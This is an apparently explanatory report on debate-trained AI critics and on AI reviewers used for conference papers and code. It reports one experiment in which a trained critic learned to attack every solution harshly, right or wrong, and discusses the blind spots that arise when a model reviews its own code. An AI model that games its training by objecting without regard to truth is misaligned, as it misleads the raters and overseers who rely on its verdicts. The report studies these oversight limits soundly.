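Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. They used debate to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. For comparison, they trained one version without a critic and another on true answers. Accuracy on new problems rose in all three versions, and the debate version scored between the other two. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the versions hardly differed. These results come from a single set of runs, too few to estimate the size of the gain reliably.

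The critic, however, learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had much to learn, which may partly explain the different results.

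The solver's accuracy could rise even as the judge got worse because training depends on which solutions earn more reward, not on how many the judge accepts. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 75% to about 63%. But correct solutions still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the solver still learns to write them.

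The same judge would be much less useful for deciding whether to release an answer, because it would now reject 70% of the correct ones. The trained critic would also be of little help to human raters, who would have to work out which of its objections were real.

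## Reports from AI review in use at conferences and in code review

The training experiments used problems with known answers, so researchers could see when a critic or a judge was wrong. Conferences and software companies that use AI reviewers usually have no such answers, but they have surveys of the people who received the comments and records of what those people did next.

### An AI review for every AAAI-26 paper

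AAAI, a large AI conference, provided an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track of its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the main claim, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper. Each was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. Every paper also had at least two human reviews.

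Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee decisions could rate individual reviews, human or AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
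|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggestions for presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggestions for research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The respondents thought AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also made more errors of their own. CriticGPT likewise caught more bugs than people did and raised more false alarms.

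The averages for human and AI reviews combine authors and other respondents in different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors rate every review 0 and everyone else rates every review 1, whether a human or an AI wrote it. AI reviews would then average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, although neither kind is better. The difference in proportions probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than the other respondents did.

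Taking part was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at least 97% of the papers had no author response about the AI review. Authors who replied may have been unusually impressed or annoyed, and they knew which reviews came from AI.

Among the reviewers and senior researchers, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. But people can report an oversight only if they know about it, so an error that the AI and all the human reviewers missed doesn't affect either figure. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

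### Planted errors in AAAI papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They took 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference and had a model make 783 altered versions, each with one error. The AAAI system found 63.9% of these errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. Many people considered the system good at finding technical errors, yet it missed more than a third of the planted ones.

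The detection rate ranged from 76.4% for errors of correctness to 44.8% for errors about a paper's significance. The stage that assessed significance had caught 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out. A summary for a busy reader can therefore omit errors that the system has already found.

The detection rates have their own limits, because OpenAI models both planted the errors and looked for them, another model judged whether a review had identified each error, and the main results don't include a count of false alarms. The team did check for one kind of false statement, incorrect citations. In a sample of 100 reviews from the conference, an automatic check followed by manual inspection found only one incorrect citation out of 1,356, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

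### Google's tool for authors

Two other conferences offered authors AI feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before they submitted their papers. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, did so in November 2025, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in January 2026. The tool examines a paper in segments and did well on a small benchmark of proof errors. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Both conferences used versions built on an older model than the one benchmarked, so the benchmark's detection rate may not apply to them.

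Jayaram and colleagues report these survey results:

| Authors' answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a substantive gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not reported | 31% |

A gap counted as substantive if it took more than an hour to fix. Time spent on a repair is better evidence than a favourable rating, because authors are unlikely to spend an hour repairing a proof unless they believe the objection. Jayaram and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, so many of these gaps might have survived peer review. One author said the tool had exposed a bug that "evaded us for months", and the repair added seven or eight pages of technical material.

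The 35.4% applies to fewer people than the table suggests. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that this figure covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and that the 31% covers only those with experimental results. The retrospective also gives 869 responses instead of 733, and reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% in the later paper. The published accounts don't explain these differences.

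Even 869 responses would cover at most about a fifth of the roughly 4,500 ICML papers. If authors were twice as likely to answer the survey when the tool had found a serious gap in their work, a true rate of about 22% among papers with theory would appear in the survey as 35.4%. The true rate could also be higher than the survey figure if authors repairing a proof just before the deadline were too busy to reply.

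About 44% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly grounded, yet nearly everyone wanted to use the tool again. This makes sense if a false objection takes an author a few minutes to dismiss and a correct one saves the paper. Authors understand their own proofs, so they can often dismiss a mistaken objection more quickly than an outside reviewer. One of the respondents' most common complaints was that the tool had called a correct argument wrong.

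Google later changed the tool in response to such complaints. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues) says that the version for NeurIPS 2026 had better search and fact-checking, which reduced invented claims. In September 2026, ICLR offered authors a newer version. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues) still warns that it may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

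### A randomised trial of feedback to reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about half of 44,831 ICLR 2025 reviews to receive AI feedback on the review, not the paper. Random assignment can show whether AI feedback changes what people do, which an optional survey can't. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

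Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews assigned to the feedback group that got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if none of those reviewers made changes, 22.4% of the whole group revised their reviews, so the feedback clearly had an effect. Reviewers adopted 17.7% of the individual suggestions, according to an AI model that compared the reviews before and after.

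Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But the sample included only reviews whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies only to such reviews. Across the whole feedback group, reviews grew by an average of only 14 words more than in the control group, and the acceptance rate didn't change significantly.

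Thakkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers found in the papers. They designed the system to improve existing comments, not suggest new ones, so it would not alert a reviewer who had overlooked a false proof. It also rarely corrected reviewers' misunderstandings, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. In one case where it did, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. The feedback cited Llama 2 results already in the paper, and the reviewer asked for Llama 3 results instead. Thakkar and colleagues count this as adopted feedback, although it's unclear whether the new request improved the review.

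An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 is closer in design to assisted rating. NeurIPS planned to randomly assign reviewers to work without AI, use an AI model freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. This removes bias from an AI label, but an area chair may miss the same errors as the reviewer.

### Records from deployed code reviewers

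Software companies can observe what programmers do after reading an AI comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions they left on comments were positive.

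Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. They estimate the value of showing a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 5 more. On average, showing a comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 24 minutes, while showing one with a 20% chance wastes 2. But if the error would take 20 hours to fix later, as a gap in a proof might, even a comment with a 20% chance of being right is well worth showing. This helps explain why authors liked a tool whose feedback was often wrong.

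The best balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms is different in training. Trębacz and colleagues say it is acceptable for a checker that supplies training rewards to be oversensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there. One of the debate experiments partly supports this, because the model kept improving as its judge became harsher. The usage figures come from a reviewer tuned for programmers' convenience, so a checker used for training may find more errors and raise more false alarms.

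Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product in which several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, then check each other's findings. Anthropic used it internally for months and says that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* adds that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviews cost $15 to $25 per pull request according to InfoQ (2026), which is expensive compared with AAAI's.

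The tool reported an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. Per 1,000 lines, that is fewer than 7.5 issues in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code with little to criticise, or the tool may miss more when it has more to read. Without a list of the bugs in each change, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

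### What programmers' responses leave out

A low share of findings marked incorrect doesn't establish a low rate of false alarms, because engineers may ignore wrong findings instead of marking them. If 150 of 1,000 findings (15%) were wrong and engineers marked only one in 20 of those, they would mark seven or eight, which is under 1% of all findings. Anthropic's true rate of false alarms may be much lower than 15%, but the published figure doesn't rule out a rate that high.

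The share of comments that lead to a code change can understate or overstate precision. A programmer may agree with a comment but decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. Another may accept a mistaken comment because changing the code is easier than arguing, especially when Codex can make the change. Such a change can do harm, as when GPT-5.5 broke some of Claude's working programs.

Neither measure includes errors that the reviewer missed, which is a particular problem when the same model writes and reviews the code. Programmers acted on 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works well on Codex's code. But if the reviewer never commented on a kind of bug that Codex also fails to notice, neither percentage would change.

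Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share a blind spot, or because Codex makes fewer obvious mistakes. They acknowledge that the test covers only issues people had identified.

### Errors that surface later

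Bugs found after review are some evidence of what everyone missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer of OpenAI's merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. That rate is a better measure than the number of accepted comments, but they give no figures. The drop may also be partly due to better tests or better coding models.

Later checks of conference papers have found errors that peer reviewers missed. GPTZero, a company that sells detection tools, scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and reported 100 confirmed invented citations in at least 51 of them, about 1% of the total. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. This is the company's own count, and its tool can make mistakes. When the AAAI team used it to check citations, it labelled two as fake, but one was correct and the other was for a real paper with the wrong venue listed.

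A count of errors in accepted papers can't provide a detection rate either, because it leaves out papers that reviewers rejected after noticing an invented citation. To calculate the rate, someone would have to scan all the submissions and check which invented citations the reviewers had reported.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI comments with human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers, counting hits, misses and false alarms by how well the two sets of comments matched. This method is relatively easy and avoids asking people for their opinion of the AI, but it treats the human reviews as correct and complete, so an AI comment identifying an error that the human reviewers missed would count as a false alarm. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, scientists judged most of the unmatched AI points correct.
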